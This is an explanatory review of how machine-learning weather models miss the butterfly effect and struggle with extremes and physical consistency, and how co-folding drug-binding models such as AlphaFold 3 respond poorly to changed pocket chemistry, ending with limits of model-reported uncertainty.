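Every chaotic system amplifies small errors. In the simplest kind, errors double at a fixed rate. If they double every two days, making the initial error a thousand times smaller (about ten halvings) adds 20 days of useful forecast, and doing so again adds another 20.

The atmosphere is less forgiving because errors grow faster at smaller scales. An error in one thundercloud affects its surroundings within hours, and the disturbance then spreads to larger features. Suppose that the last doubling in an error's size, up to the scale of a large weather system, takes 5 days, and that each earlier doubling takes 0.6 times as long as the next. Even an error that starts out infinitely small then reaches the largest scale in

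$$5\,(1 + 0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots) = \frac{5}{1-0.6} = 12.5 \text{ days}.$$

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why better measurements would bring diminishing returns. Smaller initial errors grow faster, which is the multi-scale sense of the butterfly effect.

To test for it, researchers run a model many times from slightly different starting states and measure how far the winds diverge. The usual measure is the difference kinetic energy, often defined as

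$$\mathrm{DKE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2\right),$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the variances of the eastward and northward winds across the runs, averaged over the globe. In physics-based models, the smallest starting differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that this did not happen in Pangu-Weather, where small differences grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. According to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Selz and Craig later found the same problem in AI models with very different designs. Some models had seemed to show rapid growth, but much of it came from rounding errors on graphics processors.

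*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that generate their own ensembles: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and the hybrid NeuralGCM-ENS. In all four, errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should. But Chen and colleagues conclude that the models poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of errors at small scales.

The clearest evidence comes from NeuralGCM-ENS. At scales of about 400 km, its initial spread was less than a tenth of that in ECMWF's ensemble, so the spread should have grown quickly, but it shrank for a few hours and then levelled off. The other three models started with about as much spread at that scale as the atmosphere can sustain, which left little room for growth. For this reason, and because the test covered only one five-day period, it provides weaker evidence about those three models.

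### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the cause by training networks to predict the weather backwards. They kept the architecture, data and loss the same but swapped the inputs and outputs, so that a network learned to predict yesterday's atmosphere from today's. On ERA5 with a 24-hour step, the forward model was skilful for 9.1 days and the backward model for 6.5.

This should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing constantly smooth out small differences in the air, and reversing time turns that smoothing into growth. The heat equation shows how severe the problem is. A temperature ripple with wavenumber $k$, which is larger for narrower ripples, fades as $e^{-\kappa k^2 t}$, where $\kappa$ measures how fast heat spreads. Run backwards, an error of size $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon e^{\kappa k^2 t}$ and reaches size 1 after

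$$t = \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\kappa k^2}.$$

Standard double-precision arithmetic has rounding errors of about $10^{-16}$, so the logarithm is about 37. If a wide ripple normally fades by a factor of $e$ in a day, calculating it backward fails after 37 days. For a ripple a hundred times narrower, the calculation fails after about five minutes. A detailed atmospheric model contains features of many sizes, and the smallest would ruin a backward run almost immediately. Skilful predictions of the past therefore seem to violate the second law of thermodynamics, which gives time its direction.

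New observations continually correct ERA5, so it is not a closed physical system. To test whether this explained the result, Hassanzadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment on PlaSim, a simplified global climate model. Backward prediction worked there too, and the butterfly effect was missing in both directions. The past was even harder to predict relative to the future than it was on ERA5. For the 500-hectopascal height, forward skill lasted 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as backward skill on PlaSim, compared with 1.4 times on ERA5.

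### How coarse data can improve a forecast

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace all this to coarse training data. ERA5 comes from a model with grid cells about 31 km wide, and the AI models use only some of its variables, usually sampled every 6 or 24 hours. Much of the smoothing that makes the atmosphere irreversible happens in small, fast motions that these data leave out. The motions that remain are closer to reversible, and errors in them grow more slowly. A network can still learn the average effect of the small motions on large weather systems without reproducing their rapid error growth.

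They tested this idea on the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a standard toy model of the atmosphere. It has 8 slow variables $X_i$, which represent large-scale weather, each coupled to 32 fast variables $Y_{i,j}$. With the usual settings, and with a dot for the rate of change over time, the equations are:

$$\dot X_i = 20 - \sum_{j} Y_{i,j} + (X_{i+1}-X_{i-2})\,X_{i-1} - X_i,$$

$$\dot Y_{i,j} = X_i + 100\,(Y_{i,j-1}-Y_{i,j+2})\,Y_{i,j+1} - 10\,Y_{i,j}.$$

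The fast variables are damped ten times more strongly ($-10\,Y_{i,j}$) than the slow variables ($-X_i$). Solving these equations backwards in time turns the damping into growth, so the solution soon blows up.

The team trained 12 networks with the same architecture and loss. Half predicted forwards and half backwards. Some saw only the slow variables and others saw everything, with steps equivalent to between 36 minutes and 6 hours of real weather. The table gives results for some of the forward networks, with growth rates converted to doubling times:

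| System | Step | Time for a tiny error in the slow variables to double | Error after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 36 minutes | about 4 hours | – |
| Network given all variables | 36 minutes | about 3 hours | 0.038 |
| Network given slow variables only | 36 minutes | about 27 hours | 0.0056 |
| Network given slow variables only | 6 hours | about 30 hours | 0.048 |

The network with the coarsest data behaved like a real AI weather model. It forecast well but lacked the butterfly effect, and its backward counterpart was also skilful. With complete data, errors grew rapidly and backward prediction blew up, as the physics requires, but the forward forecast's error was about seven times larger. All the networks minimised squared error, so the blurring that this loss encourages cannot be the main reason the butterfly effect was missing.

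Some of the loss of accuracy may come from the networks themselves. A network that receives the fast variables could in principle ignore them when predicting the slow ones, so the extra information doesn't have to make its forecasts worse. But with 36-minute steps, the network with all variables was already almost seven times less accurate on the slow ones after one step, and its errors then grew faster.

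Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It consists of four separately trained networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, and forecasters normally use the longest steps they can. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network alone. As the step shortened from 24 hours to 1, small differences began to grow rapidly, much as they do in a physics-based model, but the time over which forecasts stayed skilful fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

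The one-hour network needs 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, and each step adds error. It also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and networks with short steps could behave unphysically near the poles. Accumulated error therefore probably explains part of the drop. More steps alone do not seem to create rapid growth, because the Lorenz network with only slow variables kept its slow growth even at the shortest step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the growth in Pangu-Weather is a real butterfly effect.

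### Which questions need the butterfly?

Physics-based weather models have long left out some physics to improve forecasts. Many filter out sound waves, which take a lot of computing time to simulate and barely affect the weather. Leaving out small, fast air motions is riskier because they do affect the weather.

A model can correctly predict large weather systems a few days ahead without reproducing the butterfly effect, so the omission is not a specification gap for that use. It becomes one when someone uses the same model to estimate how much further ahead better measurements would let us forecast. Errors in the 24-hour Pangu-Weather grow at the same rate however small they start, so the model implies that every tenfold improvement in measurement would add the same number of days to the forecast. An agency that relied on this could overestimate the benefit of a new satellite. Tests of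 ordinary forecasts would not reveal the mistake, because real starting errors are too large for the difference to show.

The omission may also affect ensembles made by slightly changing a model's starting state. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which three ways of doing this with Pangu-Weather all understated the uncertainty. Hassanzadeh and colleagues worry more about long climate simulations, whose training data are often even coarser, but they have not shown that the missing butterfly effect harms those simulations. They also note that scientists' knowledge of the butterfly effect comes largely from numerical models with flaws of their own, so an AI model that disagrees with those models is not necessarily wrong.

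### Weather without precedent

Training data also contain few extreme events. To test how this affects forecasts, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed strong tropical cyclones from a model's training data and retrained it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI models fail to forecast unprecedented extremes, but add that a model can learn about an event in one region from similar events elsewhere.

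Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead looked at real records for heat, cold and wind. As Van Velthoven and colleagues describe, they compared three AI models with ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, HRES. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural difficulty with conditions beyond their training data.

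Two later studies dispute this, because the three AI models each give a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be above or below 38°C, with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. The best forecast of the average is 38°C. On days that break the record, the temperature averages about 41°C, so this forecast is about 3°C too low. On days above 42°C, it is almost 5°C too low on average. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast is ideal.

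Ensembles avoid this problem because they can give a record some probability even when their average is below it. Wessel and colleagues scored the predicted probability of record heat with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the record fell, 0 if not). In three-day forecasts, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than ECMWF's ensemble, and WeatherGen scored 21% better. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. But the statistical correction reduced ECMWF's figure to 9–16%, so much of its disadvantage on this measure was easy to fix.

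Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's, using a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. In two-day forecasts, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Three also did better for wind, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, did 29% worse.

These scores include the many days without a record, when a forecast does well by not raising a false alarm. For heat far beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better than ECMWF's ensemble overall, but its ordinary CRPS was 18% worse on the 28 cases where such heat occurred. ECMWF's ensemble predicted this heat about eight times too often, so the AI model gained mainly by avoiding false alarms. But for extreme cold, all four AI ensembles also did better on the events that happened.

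The results also depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis for the same year, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models they tested clearly beat ECMWF's forecasts when scored against the operational analysis, but results against ERA5 were mixed. Against weather station data, which provide an independent check, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10–19% better than ECMWF's at lead times of 3 to 3.5 days.

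AI ensembles therefore seem at least as good as the physics-based one for record heat. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports this, finding that single AI forecasts were usually more informative about extremes than ECMWF's after the same statistical recalibration. But Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a local record may resemble weather from other places in the model's training data, so these results do not show that a model could forecast a kind of event absent from all its training data, the case Sun and colleagues tested.

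### Do forecasts obey the laws of physics?

Standard scores compare each variable with its true value and do not check whether the variables fit together. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, propose nine additional measures. They cover the conservation of mass and energy, the amount of wind energy at each scale, and balances between variables. One is geostrophic balance, which links large-scale winds to differences in pressure. The team applied the measures to daily forecasts throughout 2020, with these results relative to ERA5:

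| Model | Smallest scale with realistic wind energy, after 12 hours | The same, after 10 days | Average drift in total water vapour | Excess geostrophic imbalance after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 112 km | 112 km | −0.10% per day | 0.2 m/s |
| NeuralGCM (hybrid) | 315 km | 315 km | +0.02% per day | −0.5 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 km | 505 km | −0.27% per day | 1.8 m/s |
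| GraphCast | 320 km | 1,127 km | +0.18% per day | 2.1 m/s |
| FuXi | 334 km | 3,128 km | not available | 28.8 m/s |

A forecast is "realistic" if it keeps at least half of the wind energy in ERA5. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather lose fine detail as the forecast goes on, while FuXi's winds become inconsistent with its pressure field. The hybrid model was the most consistent of the AI models, but it takes about six times as much compute to train as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. All these AI models give single forecasts, so the results may not apply to the newer ensembles.

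*ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates forecasts of 820 extreme heat, cold, rain and cyclone events from 2022–2025. It defines 25 physical quantities, such as the convergence of moisture that feeds heavy rain. Each forecast gets a score of $100\,e^{-(E/S)^2}$ for each quantity, where $E$ is its error and $S$ a fixed scale. Of the six AI models, FengWu had the best overall score, at 46, and FourCastNet 3 the worst, at 36. The physics-based American model, GFS, scored 27.

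This does not mean that the AI models represent physics better than GFS. The benchmark compares forecasts with ERA5, and the AI models also started from ERA5, while GFS started from its own analysis. Scoring GFS against that analysis raised its result to 30. The score also measures errors point by point, so it may penalise a sharp, realistic feature in slightly the wrong place more than a blurred one.

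The overall ranking correlated closely (0.89) with a ranking by ordinary errors. The physical measures added more information for tropical cyclones, where the correlation was 0.70. For one cyclone, Meari, the errors of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast differed by at most 10% on each of 15 standard measures, but their physics scores were almost 10 points apart.

### Hydrostatic balance as an early warning

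A physical check can also show that a model is about to fail. In a column of air, pressure from below almost exactly supports the weight of the air above. This hydrostatic balance means that the temperature of a layer determines its thickness, because warm air takes up more room. Most AI models predict temperature and height separately, with nothing to keep them consistent. The mismatch in a layer between pressures $p_{\text{bottom}}$ and $p_{\text{top}}$ is

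$$r = R_d\,\bar T_v \ln\frac{p_{\text{bottom}}}{p_{\text{top}}} - \left(\Phi_{\text{top}} - \Phi_{\text{bottom}}\right),$$

where $R_d$ is the gas constant for dry air, $\bar T_v$ the layer's average temperature adjusted for humidity, and $\Phi$ the height multiplied by gravity.

In *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran FourCastNet 3 for up to two years, far longer than the forecasts it was built for. All 20 runs that started in 2021 eventually blew up. In each run, the average mismatch crossed a fixed threshold, equivalent to about 16 metres of height, at least 58 days before the blow-up. When the mismatch crossed the threshold, the global surface temperature typically still looked normal.

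They then corrected the runs without retraining the model. Once the mismatch crosses the threshold, their method moves the predicted heights up to a tenth of the way towards balance at each step. It also limits extreme winds in the tropical stratosphere and abnormal surface temperatures. All 20 corrected runs lasted two years, as did another 20 started in 2023. They kept at least about 93% of the real variability of storms.

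Every run failed when the correction left out the height adjustment, which restores hydrostatic balance. Without the wind limit, 12 of 20 failed, so restoring that balance was necessary but often not enough. None of the 20 failed without the surface temperature limit.

Building hydrostatic balance into training can also help with shorter forecasts. *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance* (2025) reports that adding it to the loss as a soft constraint improved predicted heights from about the seventh day. However, models should not aim for perfect balance. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) notes that real air departs from it, especially in severe windstorms and at sharp fronts. In the tests by Kasteleyn and colleagues, the AI models became more balanced than ERA5 as their forecasts grew longer, probably because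 they had smoothed away real detail.

A small mismatch also does not guarantee a good simulation. In long runs, Pangu-Weather's simulated atmosphere cooled at every level and lost most of its seasonal variation in the Arctic. Heights fell along with temperatures, so the two stayed consistent and the mismatch never crossed the threshold.

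## Do drug-binding predictions change when the chemistry does?

Drug designers routinely swap one group of atoms for another, or ask whether a drug will still work after its target mutates. They need a model that predicts how such changes affect binding, but the usual tests check only where known molecules bind.

Most drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that attach to a protein. A co-folding model predicts the joint structure of the two from the protein's amino acid sequence and a line of text listing the ligand's atoms and bonds. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known such model. AlphaFold 3 first collects and aligns the sequences of related proteins. A large network uses these to describe how each part of the protein and ligand relates to every other part. A second network then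 starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step until a structure remains. It learned to do this from experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Its training omits the penalties for unrealistic geometry that the previous version needed, so any chemistry it learns comes from examples.

To score a predicted pose (the ligand's position and shape), researchers line up the predicted pocket with the real one and calculate the root-mean-square deviation over the ligand's $n$ atoms, leaving out hydrogen:

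$$\mathrm{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\hat x_i - x_i\|^2}.$$

A pose usually counts as correct if this is below 2 Å, slightly more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond.

Co-folding models also estimate their own accuracy. The pLDDT score, from 0 to 100, predicts how accurate the distances around each atom are. Users treat values above 70 as confident and above 90 as very confident. The ipTM score, from 0 to 1, estimates how accurately the model has placed the protein and ligand relative to each other.

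AlphaFold 3's main test for ligands was PoseBusters, a benchmark that originally contained 428 complexes. On the benchmark's second version, AlphaFold 3 got about 81% of poses right without being given the binding site, and over 93% with it. AutoDock Vina, a conventional docking program, gets about 60% right when given the site. Docking programs try many positions for the ligand in a usually fixed protein structure and score each with an approximate energy formula.

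A model could do well on this benchmark despite a specification gap. In the training data, a protein's overall sequence and the chemistry of its pocket nearly always go together, much as CO2 and sea temperature do in the climate record. A model could therefore find the right pocket by recognising the protein family, without learning which forces hold the ligand there. It would pass a test on similar natural proteins and fail only when the pocket changed while the rest of the protein stayed the same.

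### Rewriting the binding site

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) made this kind of change in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. They tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their first target was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Several positively charged side chains in the pocket help hold the negatively charged ATP. The CDK2–ATP complex was in the training data.

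They replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains came within 3.5 Å of ATP, in three different ways. Glycine has almost no side chain, so it removes the attractions. Phenylalanine is bulky and repels water, so it also fills the pocket. For the third test, they replaced each amino acid with one of very different polarity $p$ and volume $v$. They measured the difference $d$ between the old amino acid (1) and the new one (2) by

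$$d^2 = \frac{(p_1 - p_2)^2}{\sigma_p^2} + \frac{(v_1 - v_2)^2}{\sigma_v^2}.$$

Dividing the differences in polarity and volume by their standard deviations, $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_v$, puts them on a common scale. The substitutions included replacing a positively charged lysine with glycine and a small, negatively charged aspartate with a bulky tryptophan.

They also ran physics-based simulations that repeatedly pushed ATP in and out of each pocket, to estimate how often it would stay within 2 Å of its original pose:

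| Change to the CDK2 pocket | What the four models predicted | Simulated chance of the original pose |
|---|---|---|
| None | All found the binding mode, with errors from 0.2 Å (AlphaFold 3) to 2.2 Å (RoseTTAFold) | 61% |
| All glycine | All kept the same binding mode | 42% |
| All phenylalanine | Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold kept ATP fully inside; the other two still favoured the old pocket | 0% |
| All dissimilar | All kept ATP in the original site | 0% |

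In several predictions for the second and third tests, atoms overlapped, which is physically impossible. The models did respond to some of the new chemistry. For example, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 stacked the flat end of ATP against a newly introduced tryptophan, which is a favourable arrangement in itself.

The second target was MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex that none of the four models had trained on. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 predicted the correct pose for the natural protein and nearly the same pose after each of the three changes to seven amino acids. RoseTTAFold never predicted the correct pose. The failure therefore extends beyond memorised complexes, although MEK1 belongs to the same large enzyme family as CDK2, and the inhibitor binds in the ATP site that the family shares.

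Masters and colleagues then repeated the three changes on 285 varied complexes with AlphaFold 3. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 78% matched the true pose when the pocket was intact. After disruption, 42–52% still had that pose, depending on the type of change. They checked features including protein family, number of training examples and pocket properties, but found none that identified the vulnerable complexes.

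They suspect the sequence alignment is part of the cause. A search for relatives of the altered protein probably returns the same sequences and structures as before, so much of the model's input doesn't change. They did not test this by withholding the alignment.

### Changing the ligand

Masters and colleagues also altered the ligand while keeping the protein unchanged. Glucose binds to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase mainly through hydrogen bonds from its alcohol groups. They capped these alcohols one by one with methyl groups, which removes the hydrogen bonds and takes up space. Chai-1 placed the sugar outside the pocket after the first methyl group was added. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold shifted it out gradually as more were added, though it stayed nearby, and Boltz-1 still placed the fully capped sugar close to its original site.

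They describe Chai-1's immediate response as the expected one, but their simulations suggest it came too early. The simulated sugar kept its pose 91% of the time when unmodified, 81% with one methyl group, 6% with two, and never with three or more. AlphaFold 3's slower response may therefore have been more accurate when the first methyl group was added.

The other test replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with one, two or three positively charged groups, which the positive pocket should repel. One positive group had little effect on any model's prediction. With three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out of the pocket, but RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 hardly moved it. In the simulations, none of these ligands kept the original pose. But that measure includes the charged tail, so a ligand would also count as having left its pose if only its tail swung away. The partial shifts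 predicted by AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 could therefore be roughly right.

### How far the inference goes

Nobody has solved the structures of these altered proteins, so the expected outcomes rest on chemical reasoning and, for CDK2 and glucose dehydrogenase, on simulations with approximate force fields. The glycine test is the weakest of the three. In the simulation, the odds that ATP stays bound fall only by about half, from 1.6 to 0.7, because ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and nothing blocks its way in. A model that leaves ATP in the glycine pocket may therefore not be wrong. The other two tests give much clearer evidence. In the larger study, at least 42% of the confident predictions kept the original pose under every type of change.

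The altered proteins are also so unlike natural ones that a real protein with 11 such changes might not fold properly, leaving no correct pose to predict. A co-folding model has to place the ligand somewhere anyway. Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, note that structure predictors often train only on molecules that do bind, so their confidence describes the pose on the assumption that the interaction is real. Putting ATP in its old pocket is then a guess about where it would bind, not a prediction that it does. The overlapping atoms are still errors, however, and Lu and Huang note that confidence did not fall substantially when the charges changed.

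The results show that these models' predictions can be insensitive to the chemistry of a pocket, but the models may still have learned some chemistry. Many of AlphaFold 3's predictions changed when the pocket did, and some of the modified ligands moved in the right direction.

More realistic changes also lead to prediction errors. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predictions with experimentally measured changes in protein shape after single mutations. AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 both had limited accuracy, especially for the mutations that disturbed the protein most. These results concern the protein's shape, not the ligand's pose, but the experimental measurements avoid the objection that the right answer is unknown.

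Drug designers also need to predict selectivity, which is whether a drug will bind its target but not similar proteins. *Discovery of Covalent Ligands with AlphaFold3* reports that AlphaFold 3 could help separate active molecules from decoys. However, it often gave molecules designed for one enzyme good scores against other enzymes with a reactive amino acid in a similar position. Some of those molecules may really bind to several enzymes. Even so, the paper describes AlphaFold 3 as currently unsuitable for predicting selectivity.

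### Does success depend on familiar complexes?

Tests on new complexes use real chemistry and have known answers. The broadest is Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 complexes that became public after the training cutoff of September 2021. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt et al., 2026) used it to compare AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. Each complex received a similarity score from 0 to 100, which is high only if some training complex has both a matching pocket and a ligand that overlaps in shape and chemical features. A prediction counted as correct if its RMSD was below 2 Å and its distances between the protein and the ligand were accurate. All four models did worse as similarity fell.

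Škrinjar and colleagues docked each ligand back into the true protein structure with a physics-based program. It worked about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data, so the unfamiliar complexes were not inherently harder. They also copied the ligand pose from the most similar training complex. For familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy by the 2 Å criterion, so a method can score well on them without modeling much of how ligands bind.

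This affects how to interpret the 81% on PoseBusters, because 87% of that benchmark's complexes have a similarity score above 50. The developers excluded later structures from training, but a later structure can still closely resemble an earlier one.

The models usually found the right pocket, even for unfamiliar complexes, but then placed the ligand wrongly within it. They did better on ligands that occur in many proteins, such as the helper molecules that enzymes share, but most drug-like molecules appear in few structures. Training on one ligand in many pockets may help a model separate the ligand's chemistry from the protein's identity, much as the random-CO2 simulations helped the climate emulator.

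Two other studies found no clear link between accuracy and similarity. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested predictions against their own unpublished crystal structures of Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Of 551 structures, 489 were clear enough to use. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 got about 70% of the poses right and Boltz-2 got 53%, compared with 40% for the docking program DOCK3.7. AlphaFold 3's errors were no larger for ligands that differed more from earlier Mac1 ligands.

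In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) tested Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1, on 253 complexes from GPCR families absent from its training data. GPCRs are receptors in the cell membrane and a major class of drug targets. Even with a looser threshold of 2.5 Å, the top-ranked pose was correct in only 37% of cases. Boltz-1x usually predicted the membrane-spanning part of the receptor accurately, with an average error of 1.4 Å, but its median ligand error was 3.5 Å. It often placed ligands that bind at secondary sites in the receptor's main pocket. Similarity to the training data did not predict accuracy within this set either.

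The disagreement probably comes partly from how each study measures similarity. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, while Zhang and colleagues compared the receptor sequences and ligands separately. Škrinjar and colleagues combined the pocket with the ligand's position in it, and found that conventional measures of sequence or ligand similarity miss many close matches. A Mac1 ligand can differ chemically from earlier ligands and still bind much like one of them. Up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 structures were public before the training cutoffs, and most of the new ligands belong to four chemical groups. The Mac1 and GPCR sets also each cover a single kind of protein, so they vary less, which makes a trend harder to see.

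The Mac1 result supports using co-folding to improve a series of related molecules in a well-studied pocket, but it gives less reason to trust the predicted protein structure. AlphaFold 3 missed all 20 cases in which a loop had swung open by about 8 Å. It also found only 4 of 19 cases in which the protein's backbone had twisted, although it often placed the ligand correctly anyway. A chemist with a new kind of ligand should first look for the closest training complex, but even a close match doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because a small chemical change can alter the pose.

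The GPCR study suggests using predictions as a starting point for physics-based methods. In 84 complexes, Boltz found roughly the right pocket but the wrong pose. Docking programs recovered a near-correct pose among their top five for 45 of these. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the structures could reproduce measured binding strengths for 14 series of related molecules. Five series had a structure that passed this test with the ligand in the right place before refinement, and 13 did afterwards. Most of the team works at Schrödinger, which sells the refinement software.

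A prediction could pass the binding-strength test with the wrong pose. One Boltz prediction flipped the ligand, placing it 9.7 Å off, but still passed because only the molecule's symmetrical middle varied across the series.

### What the confidence scores are good for

In the GPCR study, the ipTM score helped distinguish correct poses from incorrect ones. More than 75% of poses with a score above 0.95 were correct, and poses that put a secondary-site ligand in the main pocket consistently scored below 0.80. On Mac1, AlphaFold 3's confidence in the ligand was higher for a correct pose than for an incorrect one about 76% of the time. But AlphaFold 3 also gave a confidence score of 86 to one ligand that every method placed wrongly.

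The scores are less useful for choosing among predictions of the same complex. In the Runs N' Poses test, each model generated 25 structures, and the one it ranked highest was usually not much better than one picked at random. Users also cannot apply the same threshold to every model, because the ipTM cutoff that best separated correct from incorrect poses ranged from 0.75 for Chai-1 to 0.99 for Protenix.

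Drug discovery also requires deciding which molecules bind at all. Kim and colleagues reused laboratory results from three earlier docking searches, in which researchers had chosen molecules mostly for their good docking scores. The table shows how often each method would score a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder, where 50% is chance:

| Target | Molecules tested | Binders | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted binding strength | Docking score |
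|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 201 | 56% | 84% | 79% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 247 | 61% | 68% | 77% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 205 | 46% | about 71% | about 71% |

The comparison favours docking, because docking had selected the molecules. AlphaFold 3's confidence was still close to chance on two of the three targets. This fits Lu and Huang's point that such a score is calculated on the assumption that the molecule binds. Boltz-2, which has a separate component trained to predict binding strength, did much better.

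### Poses that break chemical rules

A pose within 2 Å of the true pose may still be chemically impossible. The PoseBusters software tests for this by checking bond geometry, energy and overlap between atoms. One test requires the distance between each protein atom and each ligand atom to be at least 0.75 times the sum of their standard radii. Another compares chirality, or handedness, because a drug and its mirror image can act very differently.

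Across the four models in the Runs N' Poses test, 23% of predictions failed the distance check and 16% had the wrong handedness. About 70% of the otherwise correct poses passed every check, with similar shares for familiar and unfamiliar complexes. In one example, all four models gave part of a ligand the wrong handedness even though the input specified the correct one. Škrinjar and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied a similar group in the closest training complex.

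Boltz-1x fixes most of these errors by steering the atoms away from impossible arrangements while it generates the structure. It passed far more of the checks than Boltz-1, but its success rate hardly changed and was still lower for unfamiliar complexes. The steering enforces rules that any acceptable pose must obey, but many wrong poses also obey them.

### Have newer models improved?

Boltz-2's training data covered almost two more years of structures, but this did not clearly help it with unfamiliar complexes. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the new data made more of the test complexes familiar without improving results on the rest. In the GPCR study, Boltz-2 improved mostly on the 73 complexes added to its training data, and it did not differ significantly from Boltz-1x on the other 180. Its result on Mac1 was weaker despite its later training cutoff.

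Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, sampled structures that Boltz-2 rarely generates. Some of the model's behaviour was chemically sensible. The enzyme p38α has two pockets, and when one ligand was alone, Boltz-2 almost always put it in the ATP pocket. When Hasyim added a second drug that occupies the ATP pocket, Boltz-2 moved the first ligand to the other pocket, as in experiments, but its training data included similar arrangements.

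The MEK1 test structure was old enough to be in Boltz-2's training data. The model produced the correct pose 92% of the time and a second pose 8% of the time. A physics-based calculation found no stable state at the second pose. Hasyim suspects the second pose came from other training structures, because two thirds of those showing MEK1 with ATP-like molecules have a similar chemical group in the same place.

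The largest reported improvement comes from Isomorphic Labs, which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind. In February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult benchmark of unfamiliar complexes. The older models did worst on this kind of complex, but the improvement does not show whether predictions change correctly when someone alters the pocket. IsoDDE is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot easily repeat the mutation tests on it. In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results for molecules that were designed with IsoDDE and had not yet entered clinical trials.

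## Why does the model's own uncertainty miss the gap?

Co-folding models' confidence stayed high when researchers changed the charges in a binding pocket. Other measures of uncertainty, such as error bars and forecast probabilities, can fail in the same way, because a model calculates them as if its specification were adequate. Suppose a model gives a 95% interval for some quantity, but there is a 20% chance that its builders left out something that matters for that quantity. The probability that the interval contains the true value could then be as low as 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. The model cannot estimate the 20%, because neither its data nor its loss provides information about that chance.

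Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the scatter that would remain even with a perfectly known model, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. If $f$ ranges over the acceptable functions, the variance of a prediction $y$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_f\left[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid f)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_f\left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid f]\right)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

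*Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty Quantification in Weather and Climate Models* (Mansfield and Christensen, 2025) uses the Lorenz 96 toy atmosphere to separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variability in the training data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from poorly constrained parameters. Epistemic uncertainty covers only disagreement among the functions the model's builders considered, not everything they don't know. If all of those functions lack friction, neither kind of uncertainty accounts for it.

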